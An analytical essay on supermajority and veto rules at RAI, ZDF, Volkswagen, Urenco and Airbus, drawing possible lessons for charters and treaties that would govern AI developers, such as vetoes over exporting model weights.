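According to Zazoom's *Riforma Rai la maggioranza se la vota da sola sfidando l’Ue* (2026), the majority's senators approved the reform in committee on their own, and the opposition accused them of violating the Media Freedom Act and wanting to control RAI forever. It is hard to tell from Article 5 of the Act whether they violated it, because the article requires fair procedures but does not mention supermajorities. A government could follow an open procedure with published criteria and still get its own candidate appointed.

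The bill stalled again over money. The Senate's environment committee finished voting on amendments on 30 September, and party leaders had scheduled the floor debate for 26 November. But on 9 October Radiocor reported that the final committee vote was on hold. The budget committee was waiting for the Economy Ministry to explain the cost of a possible cut in the licence fee, since other public money would have to replace the lost revenue. It also wanted clarification of a clause that would start the appointment of a new board within 30 days of the law taking effect. The reform had still not passed on 20 November, when La Russa said Parliament ought to pass it before the next election.

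The practice of sharing out RAI among parties has outlived the parties that began it. In July 2026, Domani's *Rai, dimissioni in blocco dalla Vigilanza* still used the verb *lottizzare* (to parcel out) to describe what the right was doing at RAI.

### The German one-third cap

Germany has tried to limit how many politicians sit on its broadcasting councils, whichever party they come from. In 1961 the Federal Constitutional Court stopped Chancellor Konrad Adenauer's plan for a federally controlled television company, ruling that the state may not dominate a broadcaster directly or indirectly. The federal states (Länder) then founded the national channel ZDF by treaty. A Television Council, which had 77 members by the 2000s, elected ZDF's director-general and supervised its programmes. An Administrative Council of 14 approved the budget and the most senior appointments.

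In 2009 the director-general, Markus Schächter, wanted to give the editor-in-chief, Nikolaus Brender, another term. The reappointment needed nine votes, three fifths of the Administrative Council. Roland Koch, the Christian Democrat premier of Hesse and a member of the council, opposed it, citing falling news audiences. Thirty-five professors of constitutional law protested in an open letter that politicians were trying to push out an independent journalist. On 27 November the council split seven to seven, and Brender lost his post when his contract ended.

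The supermajority requirement made this easier. Brender's contract would run out unless renewed by nine votes, so six votes against him were enough to remove him.

Rhineland-Palatinate and Hamburg challenged the ZDF treaty in court, and the Constitutional Court ruled on 25 March 2014. It reasoned that the broadcaster's councils exist to represent the variety of views in society and to keep the broadcaster from becoming a tool of the state. Politicians may sit on the councils, since they also speak for part of the public, but they may not have a decisive influence. The court therefore limited members with ties to the state to one third of the seats.

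The court decided who counts toward the cap by what people do rather than who formally employs them. It counted anyone who makes political decisions for the state or competes for public office, and who therefore has an interest in how the news covers them. This includes ministers, members of parliament, senior political officials, mayors and delegates of political parties, but not judges or university representatives, although the state pays them.

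By this count, 34 members of the Television Council, or 44 percent, were state-affiliated: 16 from the Länder, three from the federal government, 12 from the parties and three from associations of local authorities. The Länder and the federal government held at least six of the 14 seats on the Administrative Council, just enough to block an appointment that needed nine votes.

The judgment also blocked some ways of getting around a cap. Governments may not decisively influence who fills the remaining two thirds of the seats. The premiers had done so by picking from names that churches, unions and other associations submitted. Members must be free from instructions, and nobody may dismiss them without serious cause. The councils must give the public some information about their work. Justice Andreas Paulus thought the majority had not gone far enough and wanted the councils to be largely free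 of state representatives.

The Länder amended the treaty, with effect from 2016. The Television Council now has 60 members, 20 of them from governments and local authorities, and the parties no longer have their own seats. The Administrative Council has 12 members, four of them from the Länder. If an appointment needs three fifths of those 12, or eight votes, five members can block it, so the four from the Länder would need one more member to do so.

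### Circles of friends

Allies are not hard to find, because members of both councils have long formed informal "circles of friends" (Freundeskreise). One circle leans towards the Christian Democrats and the other towards the Social Democrats, and representatives of churches, unions or sports associations can join either. The circles meet before official sessions to discuss the agenda and agree on candidates. They help explain the Brender vote, in which seven members voted against him although there were only six government seats.

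The circles continued after the judgment. Leonhard Dobusch, an organisation scholar who joined the Television Council in 2016 to represent internet users, described their role in a series of columns for netzpolitik.org. When the council chose a new director-general in July 2021, the press treated Norbert Himmler as the conservative circle's candidate and Tina Hassel as the other circle's. Neither received the required 36 of 60 votes in the first two ballots. Hassel then withdrew, and Himmler won the third.

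Most of what outsiders know about the circles comes from members and journalists, since the circles have no legal status and no duty to publish minutes. Nobody seems to have measured how often they decide a vote in advance. They may be harmless, since 60 part-time members need some way to prepare, and a circle that includes bishops and trade unionists is harder for a party to control than a parliamentary group. But the one-third cap applies only to members who hold office, and a party can also exert influence through members who don't. Registering the circles, with lists of members and short records of what they agreed, would make that influence easier to see while still letting members talk before a meeting.

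## Volkswagen and the 80 percent rule

Lower Saxony, the German state where Volkswagen has its headquarters, can block major shareholder decisions at the carmaker on its own, whereas the parties at RAI had to agree with one another before they could fill the board. The state holds 20 percent of Volkswagen's votes, and a 1960 law sets the approval threshold for these decisions so high that 20 percent is enough to defeat one. Lower Saxony cannot run Volkswagen alone, but the company cannot merge or change its charter without the state's consent.

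### The 1960 law

After the Second World War Volkswagen had no undisputed owner. The Nazi regime had founded it, partly with money confiscated from trade unions. The British, who ran the factory after the war, put the company in public trusteeship, according to an explainer that Euronext carried. The federal government and Lower Saxony both claimed it, and in 1959 they agreed to turn it into a stock company. Each kept 20 percent, small investors bought the rest, and the proceeds went to a charitable foundation. Schmid and Buhr reproduce the law that followed on 21 July 1960. Its main protections were these:

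- no shareholder could cast more than 20 percent of the votes, however many shares it owned;
- decisions that normally need three quarters of the shares at a meeting needed more than 80 percent;
- the federal government and Lower Saxony could each appoint two members of the supervisory board, which oversees the managers;
- building or moving a plant needed two thirds of that board.

The federal government sold its shares in the 1980s, but Lower Saxony kept its stake. According to a second explainer on Euronext, from August 2026, the other votes belong to Porsche SE, the investment company of the Porsche and Piëch families (53.3 percent), Qatar (17 percent) and all other shareholders (9.7 percent).

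Suppose the managers want to spin off the parts business, and every shareholder except Lower Saxony votes in favour. If all the shares are represented at the meeting, the proposal gets exactly 80 percent and fails, because it needs more than that. At an ordinary German company it would pass, because 75 percent is enough. To block it there, Lower Saxony would need allies with a little over 5 percent of the votes.

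Absences help Lower Saxony because the rule counts only the shares at the meeting. If none of the small shareholders attend, Lower Saxony has 20 of 90.3 points, or 22 percent, and the proposal gets 78 percent, which is still short of 80 but above 75.

### Twelve seats out of twenty

Employees and their unions fill ten of the supervisory board's 20 seats. Shareholders fill the other ten, and Lower Saxony names two of those. Building or moving a plant requires a two-thirds majority, or 14 votes, so any seven members can prevent it.

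Most other decisions need a simple majority. The chair, who normally comes from the shareholders' side, has a casting vote in a 10–10 tie. Shareholders at most large German companies will therefore win if they stay united. At Volkswagen, however, the state's two members can side with labour, which makes the vote 12 to 8.

| Decision | Votes required | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Merger, spin-off or charter change | More than 80% of the shares at the meeting | Lower Saxony alone |
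| Building or moving a plant | 14 of 20 board members | Labour alone |
| Other major plans that go to the board | Simple majority, with a casting vote for the chair | Labour and Lower Saxony together |

The plant rule does not mention closures. A simple majority would arguably be enough to shut a factory without moving its work elsewhere, and labour would then need the state's two votes to stop the closure.

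### What the European Court of Justice struck down

The European Commission thought the law discouraged investors from other EU countries. It sued Germany in March 2005 (Zumbansen and Saam, *The ECJ, Volkswagen and European Corporate Law*). On 23 October 2007, the European Court of Justice ruled in case C-112/05 that Germany had restricted the free movement of capital. *The Volkswagen Law Restricts the Free Movement of Capital* (European Court of Justice, 2007) lists the offending provisions as the 20 percent voting cap, the 20 percent blocking minority and the two governments' right to appoint board members.

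The judges objected to the combination of the voting cap and the blocking minority, according to the Niedersächsische Staatskanzlei, the office of Lower Saxony's premier. Under the cap, an investor who bought 60 percent of the shares could cast no more votes than the state could with 20 percent. The 80 percent threshold let the state block decisions with a smaller investment than company law usually requires. Germany argued that the rules protected workers and small shareholders, but the court said Germany had not shown why protecting workers required governments to have a special and permanent position in the company.

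Germany repealed the cap and the appointment rights in 2008 but kept the 80 percent threshold. The Commission had objected to keeping the threshold while the change was still a draft. According to EUbusiness, it also complained that Volkswagen's articles of association contained equivalent rules. It took Germany back to court and lost on 22 October 2013, in case C-95/12 (Agence Europe, *Commission loses Volkswagen Law case*, 2013). The judges held that Germany had complied by repealing the cap, because the 2007 judgment had condemned the threshold only together with the cap.

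The judges decided only that Germany had obeyed the earlier judgment. They left open whether an 80 percent rule would survive a fresh challenge on its own, although the news report *EU Top Court Holds Up State's Say In Volkswagen* presented the ruling as confirming that the law meets European requirements. The judges did not rule on the two-thirds vote required for decisions about plants in either case, because the Commission had not challenged it.

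Lower Saxony also kept its board seats through the company's articles of association, which let it appoint two members for as long as it holds at least 15 percent of the ordinary shares, according to Volkswagen's *Annual Report 2025*. The articles repeat the 80 percent threshold too. If the German parliament repealed the 1960 law, shareholders would probably still need more than 80 percent to remove the threshold from the articles, so Lower Saxony could block the change.

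### Porsche's failed takeover

Porsche, then a separate and much smaller carmaker, tried to take over Volkswagen in 2008. It had bought about half of the ordinary shares and wanted an agreement that would let it direct Volkswagen's managers and draw on its cash. That agreement needed an 80 percent majority, so Lower Saxony could block it. Just Auto describes the law as a barrier to the bid, which collapsed. Volkswagen later bought Porsche's car business.

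It is uncertain how much the law contributed to the failure of Porsche's takeover. Porsche had borrowed heavily to buy the shares, and credit became scarce in the financial crisis. The takeover might have failed even without the law, or Porsche might have paid its debts with Volkswagen's money if Lower Saxony had been unable to stop it.

DW's *Germany in the Dock* (2008) reports the European Commission's view that Lower Saxony has a de facto veto over takeover bids. The state can block a complete takeover, but it cannot stop anyone from buying shares. The families behind Porsche now hold more than half the votes but still need the state's agreement for the largest changes.

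### Plant closures in 2024 and 2026

In September 2024 Volkswagen cancelled a decades-old job guarantee. The works council, which represents employees inside the company, soon said that management wanted to close at least three German plants. After strikes, Volkswagen and the union IG Metall reached a collective bargaining agreement in December to cut more than 35,000 German jobs by 2030, largely without forced dismissals, and to keep the large plants open. It is hard to separate the effect of the vetoes from that of the strikes.

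The dispute returned in June 2026, when a magazine reported that the chief executive, Oliver Blume, wanted to cut up to 100,000 jobs worldwide and close four plants after 2030. Walsroder Zeitung's *Volkswagen* (2026) lists the plants as Hanover, Emden, Zwickau and Neckarsulm. On 9 July the supervisory board rejected the restructuring plan by 12 votes to seven, according to two company sources cited in More and Amann's *Volkswagen revamp plan blocked by labour opposition, sources say*. Industriemagazin's *VW, Porsche und die nervösen Erben* reports that all ten labour members and both state members voted against it. One shareholder seat was vacant. Volkswagen would not comment on individual votes, according to trend's *VW vor Riesen-Umbau* (2026), so the public knows the count only through leaks.

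The managers then considered bypassing the supervisory board. Under Article 111 of Germany's Stock Corporation Act, they can ask the shareholders to approve a plan the board has refused. Approval requires three quarters of the votes cast, and a company's articles cannot set a higher threshold, as Euronext explains. With Lower Saxony opposed, Porsche SE and Qatar would have had 70.3 percent. If every share voted, they would have needed another 4.7 points, just under half of the small shareholders' stake. If none of the small shareholders voted, the two would have won with 78 percent of the votes cast.

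It is doubtful that this route could also replace the two-thirds board vote on moving plants, because that requirement comes from the 1960 law and not from the articles. *Niedersachsen warnt VW vor Aushebeln der Mitbestimmung* (2026) reports that Lower Saxony's government publicly warned Volkswagen on 3 September against undermining the law. That evening the board met a day early and approved a revised plan. The vote was unanimous, according to Volkswagen's *Aufsichtsrat stimmt Zukunftsplan 2030 zu*, so nobody had to test whether the two-thirds requirement could be replaced this way.

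The works council and IG Metall said that they and the state had prevented a dangerous escalation, and that every side had shifted its position. Krull, a critic on the left, thinks the threat of a shareholders' vote worked (*VW-Aufsichtsrat*, 2026). The plan still cut another 50,000 jobs, and the closures were ruled out only for the time being. Both accounts fit the result. The veto defeated the July plan and gave labour and the state bargaining power, but less of it once the managers had a plausible way round the veto.

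Some investors say the vetoes keep too many factories open. Volkswagen delivered 4.13 million vehicles in the first half of 2026, an annual rate of about 8.3 million, and Steitz (2026) puts its capacity at 10 million. But its deliveries in China had fallen by about 26 percent, and BMW and Mercedes-Benz, which have no comparable state shareholder, were also losing sales there. The vetoes may explain why Volkswagen was slow to cut capacity in Germany, but they do not explain its lost sales in China.

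Defenders see this slowness as the law's purpose. When the Commission lost in 2013, Stephan Weil, then Lower Saxony's premier, called it a good day for the state and for Volkswagen's employees. But the state's interests can differ from those of the whole workforce. Lower Saxony has five of the company's six western German assembly plants. Of the four plants under threat in 2026, Hanover and Emden are in Lower Saxony, while Zwickau and Neckarsulm are in states with no board seats. Olaf Lies, the current premier, opposed closures in general, but if the board had to choose among the plants, his voters would expect him to save the local ones.

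### The emissions scandal

In September 2015 US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. About 11 million cars worldwide had it. Engineers had begun cheating years earlier, and throughout that time Lower Saxony had two members on the supervisory board, usually the premier and another minister.

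Nobody has shown that the state's board members knew about the diesel emissions fraud. Their vetoes did not help, because managers do not submit a fraud to the board for approval. *The Bug at Volkswagen* (2015), by Charles Elson and two co-authors, argues that the board supervised managers poorly because labour, the state and the families each had other aims. This explanation is plausible but unproven. Fiat Chrysler and Daimler, which had no such state shareholder, also paid large settlements in the United States over diesel emissions.

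The scandal also showed that a company can influence its public owner. In October 2015 Weil's office sent Volkswagen a draft of the speech he was about to give to the state parliament about the scandal, and the company proposed changes. When newspapers reported this in 2017, Weil said that he had needed to check facts and legal risks and had kept his criticism in. The legislators who heard the speech did not know that Volkswagen had seen it first.

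Shareholders later had to approve settlements arising from the scandal, including agreements with two former executives, Martin Winterkorn and Rupert Stadler. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, Germany's Federal Court of Justice voided the shareholders' approval of a settlement with insurers because the agenda had not made clear that they were giving up far-reaching claims. The court also found that the boards had told shareholders too little about what Winterkorn and Stadler could afford to pay. Both were failures to inform shareholders, which a high voting threshold would not have fixed.

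### An 80 percent rule in an AI developer's charter

Suppose an AI developer's charter commits it to outside safety testing, and changing the charter takes more than 80 percent of the votes. A shareholder with 20 percent could preserve the commitment even if the founders and every other investor wanted to drop it. The same shareholder could also preserve a testing method that had stopped working. Lower Saxony can block certain changes at Volkswagen, but its shares do not let it make the company do anything new.

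Any investor with enough shares also gets the veto. Qatar is three percentage points short of a blocking minority at Volkswagen, though nobody designed the rule for Qatar. A government with 5 percent of a developer, the size of stake that OpenAI discussed, could block charter changes alone only if those changes required more than 95 percent of the votes. Every other investor with 5 percent could then block them too. A golden share would give the government a veto without giving one to those investors.

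A public holder can be easy to capture. In September 2026, Lower Saxony's two seats on Volkswagen's supervisory board were held by its Social Democratic premier and his Green deputy, who govern in coalition, and the state's opposition had none. Anyone who won over that government would also control the state's veto.

Volkswagen's plant rule is a closer model for training runs than its shareholder threshold, because it requires a board supermajority for a specific kind of operating decision. An AI version would need careful wording. Volkswagen's rule covered building and moving plants but did not mention closing them, so managers could argue that closures were exempt. If an AI developer's charter required 14 of 20 directors to approve each new training run, managers could continue training an old model and say they had not started a new run.

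## URENCO, a uranium enrichment firm overseen by three governments

The German federal government owns no part of Urenco, which enriches uranium for nuclear power stations, but it can veto exports of the company's technology. A treaty gives Germany, Britain and the Netherlands each this power, whereas Lower Saxony's veto over Volkswagen mergers depends on its shares.

### Why three countries pooled their centrifuges

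Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction, and most power reactors need several percent. To raise the proportion, operators spin uranium gas at high speed in centrifuges, as Urenco's *Annual report and accounts 2025* explains. The heavier uranium-238 moves towards the wall, leaving the gas near the axis richer in uranium-235. Operators repeat this process to make reactor fuel, and the same centrifuges can also be used to make material for a bomb.

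Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany had each been developing centrifuges for years when a British minister announced their agreement to Parliament in December 1969 (Hansard, 1969). They signed the Treaty of Almelo the following March. According to its text, which appears in the UK government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971), they expected nuclear power to grow rapidly, wanted Europe to have its own supply of fuel, and hoped that joint industry would help European integration.

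Sharing the work also let the three governments watch one another. The treaty forbids them to help any state without nuclear weapons acquire such weapons, and the ban expressly covers help to fellow members. West Germany and the Netherlands had no nuclear weapons, but Britain did.

The British and Dutch governments each own a third of Urenco. Two German energy companies, RWE and E.ON, share the remaining third, as the Dutch foreign minister told parliament in June 2026 (Berendsen (2026), in *Opwerking van radioactief materiaal*).

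### The board and the Joint Committee

Urenco's board runs the business, while a Joint Committee of the three governments controls anything that could help someone build a nuclear weapon. The Dutch finance minister described both bodies to the lower house of parliament in *Opwerking van radioactief materiaal* (Tweede Kamer, 2020).

| | Board | Joint Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Chief executive, finance chief, independent chair and six others, two per shareholder | One representative of each government |
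| Voting | Majority | Unanimity |
| Main business | Strategy, budget, large projects, choice of executives | Safeguards, secrecy, exports, ownership |
| Who acts for Germany | RWE and E.ON | The federal government |

The Dutch government also separates its roles as owner and supervisor internally. The finance ministry manages the shares and takes no part in the committee's work. The economics ministry sits on the committee, with help from the foreign ministry. This reduces the state's conflict of interest, although all three ministers belong to the same cabinet.

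Article II of the treaty requires a unanimous vote for every decision the committee makes. These are the main matters it covers:

- safeguards, the inspections and accounting that show nobody has diverted uranium to weapons;
- the classification of secrets and the procedures for protecting them;
- transfers of information, licences for its use, and exports of equipment or materials outside the three countries;
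- the founding documents and composition of the joint enterprises, and any change to them, which gives the committee its say over sales of shares;
- the sites of major installations;
- research programmes that the three governments pay for jointly.

The committee can issue directives on these matters, which the company must carry out. The committee also advises the governments on agreements with other countries.

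If the representatives disagree about an export, the technology cannot be exported. With the 20 percent chances of capture and refusal used earlier, an outsider would win over all three governments only 0.8 percent of the time, but at least one would refuse a sound proposal 49 percent of the time. That refusal rate is reasonable when a refusal loses a customer and a bad approval could help start a weapons programme. Requiring unanimity works less well when the committee needs to act. If two governments want stricter security procedures and the third refuses, the committee cannot impose them, and the two can only tighten the rules on their own territory.

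If the governments deadlock over what the treaty means, arbitrators can settle the dispute by majority vote, unless one of the governments objects on security grounds. Since 1981, any government has been free to leave the treaty with a year's notice. A government that leaves must still protect secrets and prevent proliferation until the governments agree on terms to replace those duties.

### Extending the treaty to the United States and France

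Each time the technology moved to another country, the governments negotiated a new treaty. Hibbs and Rengifo (2013) report in *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?* that the 1992 Treaty of Washington let Urenco build a US plant, which opened in New Mexico in 2010.

The Treaty of Cardiff brought France into the arrangement in 2005. Urenco moved its centrifuge technology into the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), and the French nuclear company Areva acquired a half share, which its successor, Orano, now holds. A Quadripartite Committee of the four governments protects ETC's secrets, and shareholders have no seat on it. Germany and Britain ratified the Cardiff treaty quickly, but the Dutch parliament debated it for two years. The Treaty of Paris of 2011 allowed Areva to plan a plant in the United States with ETC's centrifuges.

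ETC supplies the centrifuges as "black boxes", so the companies that run the plants do not learn how the machines work. Hibbs and Rengifo note that a few people at the US nuclear regulator and at Urenco's American subsidiary did receive classified design information, under formal agreements, so that they could check safety or license the plant.

### The sale that never happened

By 2013 all the shareholders were willing to sell. RWE and E.ON had wanted to leave for over a decade, and Germany's 2011 decision to give up nuclear power made them more determined. The British government wanted to reduce the national debt. The Dutch government had preferred to keep the existing arrangement, but it held a majority only together with Britain. If Britain sold, the Dutch state could become a minority owner among private investors. In May 2013 the Dutch government announced that it would sell too, provided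 that new rules protected non-proliferation, nuclear safety and the supply of fuel.

The Dutch wanted the three governments to have the power to approve every shareholder, remove shareholders' voting rights, dismiss directors who created a security risk and oversee new enrichment contracts. According to Hibbs and Rengifo, officials from the other countries and possible buyers replied that nobody would want shares on those terms. Keeping more control would lower the price the governments could expect for the company.

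After more than three years of talks, the three governments agreed on a Dutch bill. RWE and E.ON rejected it on 13 October 2016. The finance minister told the Tweede Kamer that they did so because they wanted to list their shares on a stock exchange, which the package did not allow. The Dutch government never submitted the bill. The two companies had no seat on the Joint Committee, but they were able to block a plan that all of its governments supported because the new ownership structure needed their agreement as shareholders. By 2020 the Dutch government was no longer considering a sale.

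Urenco has since become more valuable to the governments. Nieuws.nl's *Duitsland wil belang in uraniumverrijker Urenco kopen* (2026) attributes this partly to the war in Ukraine, which made European countries want to depend less on Russian enriched uranium. Urenco's order book reached €27.3 billion by mid-2026, up 28 percent in six months, according to its *Half Year 2026 Unaudited Financial Results* (2026).

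In November 2026, German newspapers reported that the federal government wanted to buy the RWE and E.ON stake. According to a news agency report carried by BÖRSE ONLINE, the draft 2027 budget included €4 billion for buying energy companies, and sources in parliament confirmed the plan, although the government did not. If the purchase goes through, the three governments will own the whole company. The failed sale now looks fortunate for them, though none of them had kept its shares in anticipation of the war.

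### Britain's request for submarine fuel

Urenco announced on 29 June 2026 that Britain had asked it to help make reactor fuel for defence. British submarines run on weapon-grade uranium, which Britain stopped producing in 1962 and has since obtained from the United States. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026) examines whether the other two governments could refuse.

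The treaty bars Urenco from making weapon-grade uranium for weapons, but it does not mention submarine fuel. It reserves commercial enrichment to the partnership but does not prohibit Britain, a nuclear-weapon state, from building a separate military plant. The panel considers such a plant the most practical option. It also finds that neither the Joint Committee nor the Quadripartite Committee has explicit power to deny a member centrifuges.

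The partners could still try to block the supply through their representatives at ETC. The panel notes that this would technically be an internal company matter, so the public might learn little about it. Berendsen told the Dutch parliament that when the countries founded Urenco, Britain reserved the right to use the technology for defence, and that the company had to cooperate. It is unclear whether anyone wrote this reservation down at the time. The Dutch government said it could not publish further details and gave no sign that it would ask parliament for approval. Germany had made no public statement by July.

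The reported German purchase made the issue more contentious. Mona Neubaur is the economy minister of North Rhine-Westphalia, where Urenco has its German plant, and also heads nuclear supervision in the state. *Atomare Rüstung* (Wyputta, 2026) reports that she said the plan left her stunned, and that she objected to spending so much on the company while supporting its move towards military work.

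### Khan and the authorised exports

The most damaging transfer of Urenco's technology bypassed the Joint Committee. In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined an Amsterdam engineering firm that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner. He helped translate German centrifuge documents at Almelo in 1974 and left for Pakistan at the end of 1975 with designs and the names of suppliers. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because he had not properly received the summons.

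Pakistan used the technology in its nuclear weapons programme, and the technology later reached secret programmes in Libya and Iran, according to Hibbs and Rengifo. The treaty's security rules were already in force when Khan arrived, and all three governments could veto a transfer to Pakistan, but Khan needed only access to the documents. The partnership helped create that access, because German designs had to go through a translator before some Dutch engineers could use them.

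No comparable loss through an authorised export has become public. The operators of the New Mexico plant enrich uranium without having the full design, and Urenco sells fuel well beyond its member countries. The British government recently agreed to guarantee a loan so that Urenco could supply Ukraine's nuclear operator (UK government, *UK powers up Ukraine with £210 million nuclear fuel deal*). The Joint Committee sets limits for such contracts, and national authorities check them again when they decide on export licences. This record suggests that consent rules can work for transfers that a company openly proposes, but it doesn't prove it, because a successful secret diversion might also stay out of the public record.

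Outsiders also cannot see how the governments voted. In 2020, members of the Dutch parliament asked whether it was correct that the Netherlands had not vetoed Urenco's shipments to Russia of depleted uranium, the material left after enrichment. The minister replied that the committee's deliberations and votes were confidential, for security and commercial reasons. Under this rule, no government has to answer publicly for failing to use its veto. Some details of an export need to stay secret, but a government could often reveal that it had approved one without revealing how a centrifuge works.

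### A treaty for an AI developer

Governments could give themselves similar vetoes over a privately owned AI developer without buying any of it. A treaty could require their unanimous consent before the company gave another country its model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the working model. Some proposals for a multinational AI project would share control among governments in this way. Airbus is an example of governments dividing control mainly through shares and board seats instead.

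More partners would make a bad vote less likely but could make theft more likely. As an invented example, suppose each of three countries gives 1,000 people access to the weights, and each person independently has a one in 10,000 chance of stealing them in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is then 26 percent a year, compared with 9.5 percent if only one country's 1,000 people had access. The number of votes needed for an export does not affect this result. To reduce the risk, the partners would have to give fewer people access or make copying harder.

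Weights are also much easier to copy than a centrifuge plant. Even with Khan's designs, Pakistan took years to obtain special materials, build thousands of precise machines and learn to run them together. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. A thief would need expensive chips to run it for many users, but would not have to repeat the training. Foreign governments would have time to notice a centrifuge programme and try to cut off its supplies, but they might have only days to act after weights were stolen.

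The developer could copy the black-box arrangement by letting partner countries use a model through secure servers without giving them the weights. That would protect against dishonest customers, but the developer's own engineers, whose position would be more like Khan's, would still need some access.

The Joint Committee usually meets twice a year, which would be too infrequent for approving each model release. Governments could instead vote on lasting rules, such as which countries may host the weights and which tests a model must pass, and let a technical office apply them. An emergency halt, such as pausing a training run, should need fewer votes than an approval. A single government could be allowed to pause a model for a few days while the others met.

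A treaty would also have to settle what happens to a member's copy of the weights when that member leaves. Urenco's members keep their duties after withdrawal, but no inspector could be sure that a former partner had deleted every copy of a file. The treaty should also state whether members may use the model for their own armed forces, police or intelligence services. Britain's partners in Urenco are now dealing with the question of military use 56 years after signing, when refusing would mean a public quarrel with an ally.

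## Airbus and the retreat from Franco-German joint control

For its first seven years, the parent company of the aircraft maker Airbus, then called the European Aeronautic Defence and Space Company (EADS), had one chairman and one chief executive from the French side and one of each from the German side. Its founders wanted both sides to agree on nearly all major business decisions, whereas Urenco's governments require unanimity only for matters such as secrets and exports. The company gave up the paired posts in 2007 and most of the vetoes in 2013.

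### What needed both sides

Three aerospace companies, from France, Germany and Spain, merged to form EADS in July 2000. EADS's *Reference Document* (2001) lists the company's owners. The carmaker DaimlerChrysler and a French holding company called Sogeade each pooled 30.29 percent of the shares with the other main owners. The French state owned half of Sogeade, while the media and defence group Lagardère and two financial firms owned the other half. The Spanish state had 5.53 percent of EADS. The German federal government owned no shares, so DaimlerChrysler held the German side's votes.

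Of the 11 directors, DaimlerChrysler and Sogeade each nominated four plus one independent, and Spain nominated one. Every board decision required seven votes. If DaimlerChrysler's four directors voted no, the French side needed the Spanish director and both independents, one of whom DaimlerChrysler had nominated. The quorum included at least one director from each side, so either side could also prevent a meeting by staying away. The board decided on strategy, the yearly budget, senior managers and investments above €200 million.

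The French state had another veto inside Sogeade. Purchases and sales above €500 million, strategic alliances and some large share issues needed six votes on Sogeade's board of eight, where the state had four seats. If the state's directors blocked a proposal, Sogeade's directors had to oppose it at EADS too. A large acquisition therefore needed the consent of the French state, Lagardère and DaimlerChrysler. Deadlock was as likely as among Urenco's three governments, on the same assumptions, but at EADS a refusal could stop an ordinary business deal.

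The founders set up a procedure for resolving deadlock. Chief executives who disagreed had to take the matter to the two chairmen. A deadlocked board had to refer the matter to Jean-Luc Lagardère, who controlled the Lagardère group, and the head of DaimlerChrysler. Some disputes could then go to a shareholders' meeting at which the main owners had no vote, which left the decision to the small investors.

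If the French state vetoed a large deal and caused a deadlock, DaimlerChrysler could also make Sogeade buy all its EADS shares at roughly the market price. At EADS's initial public offering price of €18 a share, DaimlerChrysler's pooled stake alone would have cost about €4.4 billion. This gave the French state a good reason to use its veto sparingly.

Observers disagreed about whether such a company could work. In August 2000, Aviation Strategy's *EADS* blamed the complicated structure on politics, including the need for head offices in both Paris and Munich. But FlightGlobal judged early on that EADS had developed a largely conventional hierarchy below the paired posts and was delivering results.

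### Fights over the top jobs

The French and German sides fought over the chief executive posts even though each side had one. In 2004 President Jacques Chirac wanted Noël Forgeard, the French head of Airbus, to run EADS alone. DaimlerChrysler blocked the plan, according to the newspaper report summarised in DW's *No Single EADS Chief* (2004), and the main shareholders agreed to keep two chief executives.

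They then argued for months about who the two should be and what each would control. EADS held no press conference at the Paris air show in June 2005 because it had no chief executive to host one, The Independent reported. The eventual deal paired Forgeard with Tom Enders, a German. It also created two chief operating officers, according to FlightGlobal's *Executive shake-up at EADS and Airbus leaves mercurial Frenchman in control*. The sides had settled their dispute over power by adding senior posts, much as Italian parties did at RAI.

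### The A380 wiring delays

The A380, a double-decker airliner, has more than 500 kilometres of wiring. Engineers in Hamburg designed the wiring for their fuselage sections with an older version of the design software than their colleagues in Toulouse used. When the sections reached Toulouse for assembly, many of the cables did not fit, and workers had to rewire the aircraft by hand.

EADS announced a serious delay to the A380 in June 2006, and its shares fell by about a quarter in a day. In October it added another year to the delay and forecast that the delays would reduce its operating profit by €4.8 billion by 2010. Singapore Airlines received the first A380 in October 2007, about a year and a half late.

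Joint control probably contributed to the A380's delay. The French and German parts of Airbus had kept different tools and separate lines of command, and the careful balance of power at the top made it hard for anyone to impose one system. But the separate tools dated from before EADS, when Airbus was a consortium of national companies. Boeing, which had one chief executive and no state shareholders, delivered its 787 more than three years late. Large new aircraft are often late, so the A380's delay is weaker evidence against joint control than it seems.

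The response to the crisis is better evidence. Forgeard resigned in July 2006, amid the delays and accusations that senior managers had sold shares before the delays became public. France's market regulator later cleared them of insider dealing. Christian Streiff, an outsider, took over Airbus but left after about three months, having failed to get the freedom he wanted to restructure it. In February 2007 EADS postponed its plan to cut 10,000 Airbus jobs because its directors could not agree on how to divide work on the next airliner, the A350, among the countries. Until they agreed, the company's costs would stay as they were, even though it was losing money on the A380.

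### One chairman and one chief executive

In July 2007 Louis Gallois, who was French, became sole chief executive, and Rüdiger Grube, who was German, became sole chairman. Enders moved to Airbus. domain-b's *EADS management reshuffle after Sarkozy and Merkel meet* (2007) reports that the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, and the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, decided on these changes at a meeting in Toulouse.

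Germany had no direct stake in EADS at the time, and the board formally chose the chief executives, yet Merkel had helped decide who would run the company. The outcome was sensible and the meeting was public, but her involvement showed that the shareholders' agreement described only part of the power over EADS. Business Recorder reported that some politicians nevertheless complained about the limits the agreement placed on them, while Gallois defended the existing arrangement as workable.

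The 2007 change simplified management but left the main shareholders' agreement in place. Daimler (formerly DaimlerChrysler) and Lagardère wanted to reduce their holdings, which raised the question of who would replace them.

### The failed merger with BAE

In September 2012 EADS and BAE Systems, Britain's largest defence company, confirmed that they were discussing a merger. EADS's shareholders would have owned 60 percent of the combined group. The companies ended the talks on 10 October, saying they could not reconcile the interests of the governments involved.

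Most press accounts mainly blame Berlin. Germany wanted parity with France and feared that jobs and decisions would move away from its sites. Enders, who had become chief executive of EADS that year, told employees he had not expected so much resistance, especially from Berlin. Other obstacles might have stopped the deal on their own. Britain wanted France and Germany to limit their influence over a group that would do secret work for the British and US armed forces, and BAE's largest shareholder publicly opposed the terms.

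Germany could resist the merger without a shareholder's veto because it bought EADS's military aircraft, lent money for new airliners and could put pressure on a company with tens of thousands of German employees. The government's influence came mostly from outside the company's voting rules, as it had at Toulouse in 2007.

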